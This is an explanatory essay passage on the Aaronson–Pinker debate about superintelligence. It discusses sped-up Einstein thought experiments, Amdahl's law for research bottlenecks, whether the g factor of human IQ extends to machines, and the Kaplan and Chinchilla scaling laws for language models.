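Pinker next objected that Einstein was brilliant only at some things. In the early 1950s Einstein believed that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone further and proposed that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons unless it submitted to such a government. Pinker doubted that producing advice like this in seconds would lead anyone to call a machine superintelligent. He added that Einstein was also wrong about quantum physics.

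Quantum physics is a less clear example than politics, because Einstein helped to found the subject in 1905, when he proposed that light comes in packets of energy. His later attacks on it were also useful. A paper he published with two colleagues in 1935 led the physicist John Bell to prove in 1964 that no theory of the kind Einstein hoped for could match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. But Pinker's general point is sound, because thinking faster doesn't correct a mistaken conviction. A commenter called Ilio, below Aaronson's second post, imagined an "Einstein 2.0" that would produce all of Einstein's results in three milliseconds and then spend hours questioning Bell's theorem.

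Mateus Araújo replied to Pinker that a superintelligence doesn't have to be perfect in every field, and that he would consider discovering relativity in a couple of hours enough. That wouldn't meet the usual definition, because a fast Einstein would be far above the best humans in only one area.

Aaronson's own answer was to simulate a community of thinkers rather than Einstein alone. No member would have to be good at everything, since von Neumann could do the mathematics and Austen could write the novels. Members could also correct each other's mistakes. Niels Bohr argued with Einstein about quantum mechanics in the 1920s and 1930s, and a simulated Bohr could do the same at a thousand times the speed. Aaronson admitted that the Einstein example might have been unfortunate if it made people think he believed in the unlimited power of a lone genius.

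One commenter doubted that intellects could be added together, since Einstein's way of thinking might conflict with Ramanujan's and leave the combination no cleverer than an ordinary person. Aaronson's simulations only talk to one another, as scientists already do, so this objection to merging them into a single mind doesn't apply. But his argument then rests on more than facts about individual brains, because how much the group achieved would also depend on how well it shared out work and settled disagreements.

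A commenter called Alex observed that science is already a community of brilliant people exchanging ideas, and asked what was so "super" about it. Aaronson thought it "not entirely wrong" to call the existing scientific community a superintelligence, since it works out things that no individual could. But he asked what would happen if data centres could run a billion processes, each with the insight of a leading mathematician or physicist, all communicating and working at superhuman speed. It seemed obvious to him that machines would then take over important intellectual and artistic work, and he said he was still waiting for someone to explain why this was wrong.

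Aaronson's example therefore concerns minds that are faster and more numerous than ours, but no different in kind. Cross compared a difference in kind to the one between animal signals and human language. Teaching an animal more signs doesn't give it grammar, and he wondered whether AI would ever make a similar leap beyond human thought. We can't answer that question from Aaronson's example, but if fast human minds already count as superintelligent, Aaronson doesn't need minds of a higher kind to make his point.

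### Searching for theories

Pinker then argued that speed is of little use for the kind of search that science involves. A theory can be written as a string of bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits ($2^{40}$) and about a quadrillion of 50 bits ($2^{50}$). Suppose a machine tests strings blindly and needs a year to get through all those of 40 bits. In roughly the same time, a machine a thousand times as fast could get through all those of 50 bits, which are only ten bits longer. If the correct theory is 100 bits long, the faster machine may still need about a quadrillion years.

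Pinker concluded that a thousandfold increase in speed would be a "rounding error". He thought an intelligence needs to be able to look in the tiny part of the space of possible theories where true ones are likely to be, and that this ability depends on the quality of the intelligence and not just its speed.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". He first assumed an AI as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and only then sped it up. He built the example this way to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. Perhaps nothing could be better than Einstein at finding shortcuts, but Einstein had existed, so something could be as good.

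Einstein's record supports this reply. He took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, so he can't have been searching blindly. Another commenter described the notebook in which Einstein tried different pieces of mathematics until someone pointed him to Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. Einstein was using trial and error, but he made very few trials compared with the number of possible theories. However large the space of possible theories is, a search that took Einstein ten years would take the simulation less than four days.

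This answers Pinker for the theories that Einstein found, but not for the theories that come after them. Suppose that each major discovery takes twice as much thought as the last, even for someone with Einstein's gift for shortcuts. If the first takes a year, the second two years and the third four, Einstein makes five discoveries in a career of 40 years. The simulation does 40,000 years of thinking in the same 40 years. It makes the first five discoveries in 11 days, but only 15 in total.

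The doubling is invented, and nobody knows how quickly discoveries become harder. New discoveries can also make later ones easier, as Riemann's geometry did for general relativity. Even so, the calculation shows that both men could be partly right. The simulation's progress would slow sharply, as Pinker's argument suggests, but ten more discoveries on the scale of relativity would still be a remarkable achievement.

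### Davis on genius

Ernest Davis thought the example rested on a mistaken idea of genius. He asked readers to imagine a mediocre scientist in 1910 who rejected special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. If this man thought a thousand times faster, he would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great breakthroughs. Einstein was not a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and might not even have had a higher IQ. Davis concluded that whatever made Einstein a genius had little to do with speed. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about how much more would have followed.

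The example of the mediocre scientist proves that speed alone isn't enough, but Aaronson never claimed it was. Davis's doubt about what Einstein would have achieved in the rest of the thousand years is more serious. Aaronson admitted that Einstein might not have achieved much more even with a millennium and all of modern knowledge, but he called this a "radical, non-obvious position" that nobody should take as the default.

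Benzon supported Davis with an analogy. Most diamonds come from a rock called kimberlite, which is found in only a few places. A robot that digs a thousand times faster than a human miner is very valuable there, but will probably find nothing in the middle of Vermont. Benzon suggested that ideas are just as unevenly distributed, and that Einstein's way of thinking led him to a rich deposit for about a decade and then to barren ground. He later added that two equally gifted people might have very different careers because one happened to start closer to the diamonds.

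The real Einstein's life gives some support to this view. He spent much of his last 30 years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and didn't find one. But we can't infer from this what a sped-up Einstein would have done, because the real one was also growing older and working apart from most other physicists, and physicists still knew little about the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Another commenter, Bob Koerner, thought that even a simulated Einstein who never aged might stall within a week or two of finishing general relativity, if experience itself makes thinking rigid.

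Aaronson replied to Koerner that people could give the simulation many different sets of experiences and pick the best results, as they already did with the output of GPT-3 and DALL-E. This also works against Benzon's analogy. If only one starting point in a thousand is near diamonds, a thousand prospectors who start in different places can expect to find one deposit between them. But someone must be able to recognise the best results, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but harder for a novel or a theory that makes no new predictions for the next 20 years.

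Amitabh Lath, a particle physicist, raised the related problem that choosing what to work on is part of being a good scientist, and a simulated Richard Feynman might prefer to play the bongos. Aaronson answered that any goal can be combined with any level of ability, so people who wanted an AI to do physics would give it that goal. But a faithful simulation of Feynman would have Feynman's own tastes, though Aaronson's answer may hold for other AI systems.

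### Austen's next novel

Davis didn't think the community solved the problem. He saw little reason to believe that what made Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made Ramanujan exceptional, and he thought it a harmful mistake to treat intelligence as one quantity that all great minds have a lot of. He also said that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience as well as thought. A sped-up Austen in 1813 might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but her next novel would not necessarily have been *Emma*, which she published two years later, let alone *Middlemarch* or *War and Peace*.

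Aaronson responded by proposing a test in which the simulated Austen writes *Pride and Prejudice*, then *Emma*, and then a thousand unknown novels. A jury of literary scholars, brought up in a library that contained everything except Austen, reads them all without knowing which ones the real Austen wrote. Aaronson asked what Davis would say if the jury thought the new novels were just as good or better.

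The test separates Davis's doubt that the simulation would pass from the claim that even a success wouldn't count as superintelligence. It doesn't resolve that doubt. Aaronson had already asked Davis whether he thought such a community was impossible, possible but never going to happen, or likely but not superintelligent. Aaronson said that if Davis held the last view, they were only arguing about a word, and that argument didn't interest him much.

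Davis's point about experience raises a practical difficulty that the test doesn't address. An hour's conversation with an ordinary person would seem to last about six weeks to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. At that speed, Austen could hardly learn about courtship and money from people who seemed to take more than an hour to finish a sentence. She would need a whole society that ran at her own speed. Davis anticipated this too. He wrote that if one made a video of all human history and played it a thousand times faster, everything would happen a thousand times faster, and asked, "So what?"

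Speeding up the video would change nothing for the people in it, but anyone outside would receive a century of new literature and science in about five weeks. It would be strange to say that this made no difference. But nobody can speed up the real world, and the science would be worth having only if the people in the video could learn about the real world at the same speed.

Aaronson had come to think the whole debate was about "the power or powerlessness of pure intellectual ability to shape the world". If AI systems could prove great theorems, design fusion reactors from a vague description and write thousands of masterpieces, it seemed obvious to him that the future would belong more to them than to humans. He admitted he had no decisive argument for this. He hoped Davis and Pinker would at least agree that civilisation was about to find out, in a huge uncontrolled experiment, whether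 machines that only think would transform the world or "churn uselessly" for lack of material from outside.

### How much would waiting slow research down?

Pinker had already argued that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because they would run short of data. The physical world limits how quickly particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data, and scientists need those data to decide which theories to explore next.

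A simple formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that researchers spend a share $p$ of their time waiting for the world and the rest thinking. If their thinking becomes a thousand times faster and the waiting stays the same, a project that used to take one year now takes $p + (1-p)/1000$ years. The overall speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)/1000}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computer programs that can be only partly sped up.

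| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 | 2 |
| 10% | about 10 | 10 |
| 1% | about 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 500 | 1,000 |

If half of research time is waiting, even infinitely fast scientists can only double the speed of research. If a tenth of it is waiting, they can do a century's research in about ten years. Pinker's sentence is true in every row of the table, but in most rows science still moves far faster than it ever has. Aaronson had also allowed for some delay from the start, since his Einstein has to wait for experiments.

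The share of time spent waiting is close to zero in pure mathematics, where AI has recently proved famous conjectures without any experiments, and very high in a trial that follows patients for ten years. Physics has examples of both. Araújo argued that a superintelligence could have found special relativity 43 years early, because Einstein started from Newton's mechanics and the classical theory of electromagnetism, which were both in place by 1862. He thought it could also have found general relativity 53 years early, because it could have worked out the necessary geometry without experiments.

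This is plausible as far as the mathematics goes, and one important piece of evidence was also available, since astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. But Araújo had the benefit of hindsight. In 1862 nobody could have known that this small discrepancy required a new theory of gravity rather than an undiscovered planet, which many astronomers looked for. Physicists also had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to check Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. The Higgs boson took much longer to confirm. Theorists predicted this particle in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012, after building an accelerator 27 kilometres round. Faster thinkers might have designed the accelerator sooner, but digging its tunnel would still have taken time.

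François Chollet had made a broader version of Pinker's argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which two commenters mentioned below Aaronson's second post. Chollet wrote that only a small part of solving a problem happens in a scientist's brain. Much of the work happens in computers, notes, mathematical notation and other people's heads, in a process involving thousands of people over decades. He concluded that "our environment, not our brain" currently limits our intelligence. Antoine Deleforge, one of the two commenters, thought this explained what had always seemed odd to him about sped-up Einsteins.

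Chollet's objection is a good one against a single Einstein in an otherwise unchanged world, but it works less well against the community, because most of the things on his list could speed up too. Simulated colleagues would answer at once, and notes and notation would be no obstacle. Only things outside the computer, such as instruments, patients and planets, would stay slow. Chollet's argument then depends on how large $p$ is.

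The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but good thinking can reduce it. Researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them. They can run several at once if they have the equipment, and work on something else while they wait. They can also replace some experiments with simulations. One commenter thought AI systems would test many of their theories in virtual worlds. Simulation works for an aircraft wing, because engineers already know the laws of airflow, but it doesn't work for finding a new law of nature, because a simulation contains only the laws that someone has put into it.

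Better judgement can therefore add to the gain from speed. If half of research time is waiting and better choices of experiment halve the wait, the speed-up in the first row of the table rises from about 2 to about 4. A mind that runs a thousand times faster also has far longer, by its own clock, to think about each choice. But even a well-chosen clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to get better or worse.

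Knowing how much AI had sped up a field wouldn't be enough to tell how severe the field's bottleneck was. By the formula, research would go twice as fast if AI doubled the speed of thinking and there was no waiting, if thinking became three times faster and a quarter of the time was waiting, or if thinking became a thousand times faster and half of the time was waiting. In the first case, even faster thinking would speed up research further, but in the last, research could barely go any faster until someone found a way to shorten the waiting.

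## Can human IQ be extrapolated to machines?

Constantin's challenge to Pinker starts from Pinker's own defence of *g*. As Aaronson summarised her argument, *g* accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test ever devised. It also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. So it seems to measure something significant, and it might still make sense well beyond the highest level seen in humans, even if not "to godlike infinity".

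The argument applies to superintelligent machines only if *g* measures something that a machine could have, and that a mind could have more of than any human does. Whether *g* measures such a thing depends on what produces it in people.

### How psychologists find *g*

Early in the 20th century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate positively. (A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.) Someone with a large vocabulary is probably also better than average at continuing a number series, even though knowing words doesn't obviously help with that. According to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, Spearman explained the pattern by a single "general factor", which he sometimes equated with "mental energy".

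A simple way to extract such a factor is to calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Suppose there are $k$ tests, with scores rescaled so that each test has a variance, or spread, of 1. The total variance is then $k$. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could make the variance of the sum as large as we liked by choosing bigger weights.

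If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the best choice is to weight all the tests equally, at $1/\sqrt{k}$ each. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of $k + k(k-1)r$, because each test contributes 1 and each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r$. The weights divide this by $k$, which leaves $1 + (k-1)r$. As a share of the total variance, the first component therefore explains

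$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The other components explain $(1-r)/k$ each. With ten tests, the shares are:

| Correlation between tests | First component | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Pinker said that *g* is one-dimensional only in the sense that a single component "can always be extracted" from correlated scores. He is right that the calculation always produces a first component, even from ten unrelated tests, where the result means nothing. But it doesn't guarantee that the first component will be large. If each of the ten tests correlates with the others at 0.3, the first component is more than five times as large as any other.

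In real intelligence tests, *g* typically explains 40–60% of the variance, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. (Psychologists usually use factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation the tests share. It would give 30% instead of 37% in the second row of the table.) This result is a discovery about people, whose skill with words could have come at the expense of skill with shapes. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni calls *g* about as well replicated as a finding can be, but thinks its implications for how the mind and brain work are much less clear.

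One reason is that the calculation uses only differences between people. Almost everyone who takes an IQ test can recognise objects, remember the instructions for a few minutes and understand what a question is. People's intelligence depends heavily on these abilities, but they add almost nothing to *g* because test-takers barely differ in them. A machine might lack any of them.

### An IQ of 500

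IQ is also a problematic scale for machines because modern tests score people by their position in the human population. The average is set at 100, and each standard deviation, the usual unit of distance from an average, is worth 15 points. On the bell curve that the tests assume, about one person in 44 scores above 130, and one in 32,000 above 160. Only one person in 76 billion would score above 200, and that is about nine times the present world population.

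The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) points out that nobody can score an IQ of 500, however many questions they get right. Such a score would correspond to one person in about $10^{156}$, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. IQ measures how rare a performance is among humans, so it has no meaning far outside the human range.

That is a fault in the scale and doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. We could construct a "height quotient" from the heights of adult men in the same way. A five-metre giraffe would score about 800, a useless number, but it would still be five metres tall. Togelius gives mass, energy and voltage as examples of quantities that are well defined at any positive value. Constantin's argument works only if intelligence can be measured in something like metres or volts. Legg and Hutter's universal measure was an attempt at this, but it didn't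 use *g*.

### Car ratings and horsepower

Pinker replied to Constantin that *g* is useful for studying differences between people but "completely irrelevant to AI". In his view, it describes people within the restricted range they occupy, has no theoretical foundation and is only weakly linked to any account of how thinking works. He suspected that it was a global measure of "neural fitness", combining factors such as the speed of nerve signals and the amount of brain tissue.

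Pinker compared it to the overall rating that *Consumer Reports* gives a car, and to the total score in the pentathlon. A car with a more powerful engine may well have better suspension and a better sound system, and better swimmers may on average be better fencers and shooters. But these correlations don't explain how engines or bodies work. He thought that extrapolating them to a "supervehicle" or a "superathlete" was fantasy and would bring no one closer to building anything.

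In his first essay, Pinker had instead compared *g* to horsepower, writing that *g* is a variable and not a mechanism, just as horsepower is meaningful but doesn't explain how cars move. This analogy helps Constantin, because horsepower extends far beyond the range in which people first measured it, even though it isn't a mechanism. James Watt used it in the 18th century to compare steam engines with horses, and the largest ship engines now produce more than 100,000 horsepower. The unit works for both horses and engines because it measures the rate at which they do work, regardless of what goes on inside them.

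A car rating is different. Expensive cars have good engines and good sound systems because manufacturers put both into cars for buyers who can pay. A good engine does not make the loudspeakers better. The magazine decides how much each feature counts toward the rating, which would make no sense for a ship.

So it matters whether *g* is more like horsepower or a car rating. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction with thermometers and economic indexes. Several mediocre thermometers roughly agree because temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause any of them. Many psychologists treat *g* like temperature, but van der Maas and colleagues observe that a century of research has brought no agreement on where *g* comes from, and there are ways to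 explain the correlations between test scores without it.

### Correlations without a single cause

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind contains a large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In his account, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 bonds whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Each test uses 300 of them, picked at random. Two tests will then share about 90 bonds, or 30% of the bonds each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.3. Ten such tests produce a first component that explains about 37% of the variance, as in the table, although nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability.

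Thomson never said what the bonds were. Critics have also pointed to two kinds of evidence that his model would not predict: very narrow tests that are closely related to *g*, and brain injuries that damage one ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of this evidence is robust.

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a more psychological version, called process overlap theory. They think test questions require both domain-specific processes, such as handling words or shapes, and general attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Many tests draw on the attention processes, but no single process is needed for every question on every test.

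In Conway and colleagues' model, a person has to succeed in each domain separately to solve a problem. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention part has a 45% chance of solving it. Perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%. Attention is therefore a bottleneck for many kinds of test, which helps explain why scores on them correlate. They concede that the theory doesn't yet specify exactly what the attention processes are or how they relate to *g*.

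Han van der Maas and colleagues had offered a third explanation in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), which they call mutualism. They borrowed its mathematics from models of species that help each other to grow. Here the "species" are mental abilities in a developing child. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. The level $x_i$ of each ability changes according to

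$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, $K_i$, which depends on genes and environment. The number $a_i$ sets the speed. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the help that ability $j$ gives to ability $i$. When growth stops, each ability has reached

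$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose a child's vocabulary and reasoning each have a limit of 6, and each gains half the level of the other. Both settle at 12. In a second child, the limit for vocabulary is 9 and the limit for reasoning is still 6. Vocabulary now settles at 16 and reasoning at 14. Because a difference in one ability spreads to the other, the two will correlate across many children even if their limits are unrelated. A strength of one half is an exaggeration, but van der Maas and colleagues show that a few weak links between abilities are enough to produce positive correlations among all of them.

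The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to predict weaker correlations in young children, who have had less time to develop. Van der Maas and Kan replied that this misreads the model. Test scores at a single age may not distinguish mutualism from a general factor, because if all the links have equal strength, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor that affects every test equally. Van der Maas and colleagues think a general factor, overlapping processes and mutual help may all play a part.

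All of these explanations allow for a mind far above the human range. In a recent version of Thomson's model, people with more bonds have greater mental capacity, so someone could in principle have more than anyone alive. In the mutualism model, higher limits would raise every ability. But the rival explanations undermine the inference from the correlations to a single property that could be increased. They also give no reason to expect the same correlations in a machine that doesn't share human attention and had no childhood in which words helped it to reason.

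A commenter on Aaronson's post used a passage from Hofstadter to make the point about turning things up. If a shared computer slows to a crawl at around 35 users, the systems programmer can't fix it by finding the number 35 in memory and changing it to 60. The number results from many decisions about hardware and software. Engineers can raise it, but they have to work out which parts to improve, which they can't learn from the number itself.

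### Is *g* a scale even for people?

In 1927 Spearman suggested that the correlations between tests are weaker among people with more *g*. If so, *g* is least informative about people at the top of the human range, where any extrapolation would have to start. The evidence is mixed. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* cites a meta-analysis that found this tendency, although only a little more than half of its studies directly confirmed Spearman's idea, and the effect doesn't seem strong.

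Changes over time are a more serious difficulty. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007), the intelligence researcher James Flynn considered the long rise in IQ scores in 20th-century America. People with more *g* than their contemporaries tend to do better on every test, but from one generation to the next, some abilities improved while others stayed the same. Flynn argued that *g* does not explain why. So even among humans, the factor that ranks people at one moment is a poor predictor of which abilities will improve across generations. Anyone who uses *g* to forecast better AI is also using it to describe a change over time, in systems that differ from people much more than people differ from their grandparents.

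### What is the IQ of GPT-3?

Pinker joked that if superintelligence means very high IQ scores, it has existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human. Old-fashioned AI programs could beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary tests, analogies and progressive matrices (puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes). None of this would help anyone build a driverless car or cure cancer.

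He was describing several programs, each good at one part of an IQ test, rather than one program with an enormous total score. The example works because people's scores on different parts correlate, so a good memory for digits is a sign of other abilities in a person but not in a simple program. However, the example doesn't apply to Aaronson's idea of superintelligence, from which he had explicitly excluded "mere memory or calculation speed".

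More recent tests of AI can have the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into many distinct abilities and checks whether AI systems have each one, rather than relying on a single total. However, it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists built from correlations between people's test scores. The list is a reasonable guide to what a human-like AI should be able to do, but an AI that does well on one ability won't necessarily do well on related ones.

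Pinker thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3, DALL-E or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Aaronson was less sure. He thought any reasonable extension of IQ would plausibly rank dolphins above cows. He also pointed out that language models had first struggled with arithmetic, then mastered it but failed at multi-step word problems, and then largely mastered those up to high-school level. Children learn mathematics in the same order. Aaronson asked why this should happen unless there was some abstract "mathematical ability" that the models had started with very little of and were gradually gaining.

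Davis replied that it hadn't happened. GPT-3 did much worse at problems such as (1 + 7) × 3 than at a single operation on four-digit numbers. Another AI system could solve very complicated integrals, but only if the variable was called $x$ and the whole numbers in the expression lay between −5 and 5. It had no concept of a function, and no student learns calculus that way.

Even where the order is the same, the reason may be simpler. A word problem with several steps contains several sums, so a person or machine that can't do the sums can't do the problem. One that gets each step right 90% of the time will get through ten steps only about 35% of the time. Aaronson's sequence is therefore weak evidence that people and machines share a single mathematical ability, though it does show that language models were improving at mathematics.

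### Stronger than a jackhammer

A commenter called Ilay thought strength was a good model for the whole dispute. We can easily compare the strength of most people, and could probably devise a useful "strength quotient" from muscle mass, grip and similar measures. The quotient becomes less useful when we ask whether a Paralympic athlete is stronger than a couch potato, or a human stronger than a cow, and it is useless for comparing a human with a jackhammer. So a number that is useful for comparing people can be meaningless for machines, as Pinker said of IQ.

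But Ilay also pointed out that we can define a "superstrong machine" as one that is better than humans at every physical task. That definition doesn't use the strength quotient, and such a machine seems physically possible. Ilay thought nobody had built one because fitting so many abilities into one machine would be very hard and there was little money in it. Combining abilities may be easier for intellectual work, because one computer can run many programs, while a robot that threads needles and lifts shipping containers needs two very different sets of hardware.

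*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar argument by analogy with size. "Largeness" is also ill-defined, but machines can still be larger than humans. A skyscraper is taller than a container ship but not as long, so we may not be able to say which is larger, yet both are larger than a person in every dimension. In the same way, an AI could be better than people at every intellectual task even if no single scale could measure its intelligence.

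Without the scale, though, we could say that an AI had overtaken people at everything, but not that it was ten times as intelligent or that its intelligence had doubled in a year. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless systems can be put in a linear order from less to more intelligent.

Another commenter, Brian J, accused Aaronson of taking a composite score for humans and "dialing it to eleven". Aaronson answered that the qualities that set people like Einstein and von Neumann apart might have stopped at 10 for mundane reasons, such as the speed of nerve signals and the width of the birth canal. An AI has neither limit, so he saw no good reason why it couldn't reach 11 or 12, as programs already had in Go.

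He still spoke as if intelligence were a dial, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It applies separately to each thing that von Neumann did well, since the size of a baby's head doesn't limit how well a machine could do it. But the argument doesn't show that a machine that gets better at one of these things will get better at the others. In people, *g* is evidence that abilities tend to go together. To find out whether the same is true of AI models, researchers have to test many models on many tasks and calculate the correlations.

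## What is scaled when an AI model is scaled, and what improves?

Aaronson and Pinker meant different things by "scaling" in their 2022 debate. Aaronson meant adding parameters, training text and computation to language models, as companies were doing. Pinker objected to the idea that anyone could "scale" brilliance, whether by speeding it up or in some other way. Engineers can't increase brilliance, or any other ability, directly. They increase the inputs, and training then brings the model to a lower loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Useful abilities may or may not follow, and the dispute was about this last step, since the inputs and the loss have exact definitions.

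### From inputs to loss

The quantities scaled are the number of parameters, $N$, the number of training tokens, $D$, and the amount of computation used in training, $C$. For a model like GPT-3, $C$ is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For each parameter, processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of about 500 billion, so its training took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

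To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. They average the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

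Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell very regularly as the models grew. When neither data nor computation held a model back, its loss was close to

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, a 16% cut. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The corresponding exponent for data is 0.095, so ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20% if the model is large enough to use it. Details of the network's design mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

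They also advised engineers to use extra computation mainly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, a model should have about 5.5 times the parameters but train on only 1.8 times the data. Companies followed this advice, and most large models after GPT-3 also trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Three months before the debate, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They summarised their results in the formula

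$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first number is the loss that would remain for even the best possible predictor, because nobody can know exactly how a writer will continue. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Putting the sizes of the models into the formula gives these losses:

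| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

GPT-3's main problem was a shortage of data. According to the formula, even an infinite number of parameters would have lowered its loss only to 1.94 with the same training text. Chinchilla reached that loss with 70 billion parameters. It also answered 67.5% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. So in 2022 the number of parameters was already a poor measure of scale, although it was the only one Alexander used in his rough series from GPT-2 to the human brain.

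Later researchers have corrected the formula, but the advice is mostly unchanged. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original graphs and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and it implies that a model trained on GPT-3's data would need about two trillion parameters to match Chinchilla. It also implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio Chinchilla had used, whereas the original formula implied about 70. GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original study were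 ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made little difference to the best ratio.

Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice for several reasons. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that they used small models and did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds that their warm-up, the opening phase of training in which adjustments are kept small, was too long.

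Even the corrected formula is unreliable for models with far too much or far too little data for their size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues reduced these errors in *Skaling* (2026) by letting the benefit of extra data depend on model size. When they used smaller models to predict the loss of three much larger ones, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. An error of 5% is larger than the predicted gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

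### What a lower loss leaves open

Suppose a story is 500 tokens long, and one prediction in it depends on the fact that grape juice isn't poisonous. If a model raises the probability of the sensible continuation from 10% to 90%, its average loss over the story falls by only 0.004. The gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla in the table is about 15 times as large, but a model could improve that much without reasoning any better, for example by learning rarer names and phrases. The loss is averaged over everything people write, so the blunders that Marcus and Davis collected hardly affect it.

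Sceptics could therefore accept the scaling laws. Pinker thought that enormous training sets could at best make up for the lack of a world model, so he doubted that larger models would stop blundering. A commenter called lewikee thought Pinker had missed that, with GPT models, more quantity had also brought a change in quality. Both views are compatible with a steadily falling loss.

### Barak's estimates

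Boaz Barak, who placed himself somewhere between Pinker and Aaronson, wanted more numbers in the debate. He had already defined "useful general intelligence" by a share of professions rather than a scale of intelligence. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, a blog post he linked to in the comments, Barak (2022) estimated what it would cost to reach useful general intelligence by enlarging language models.

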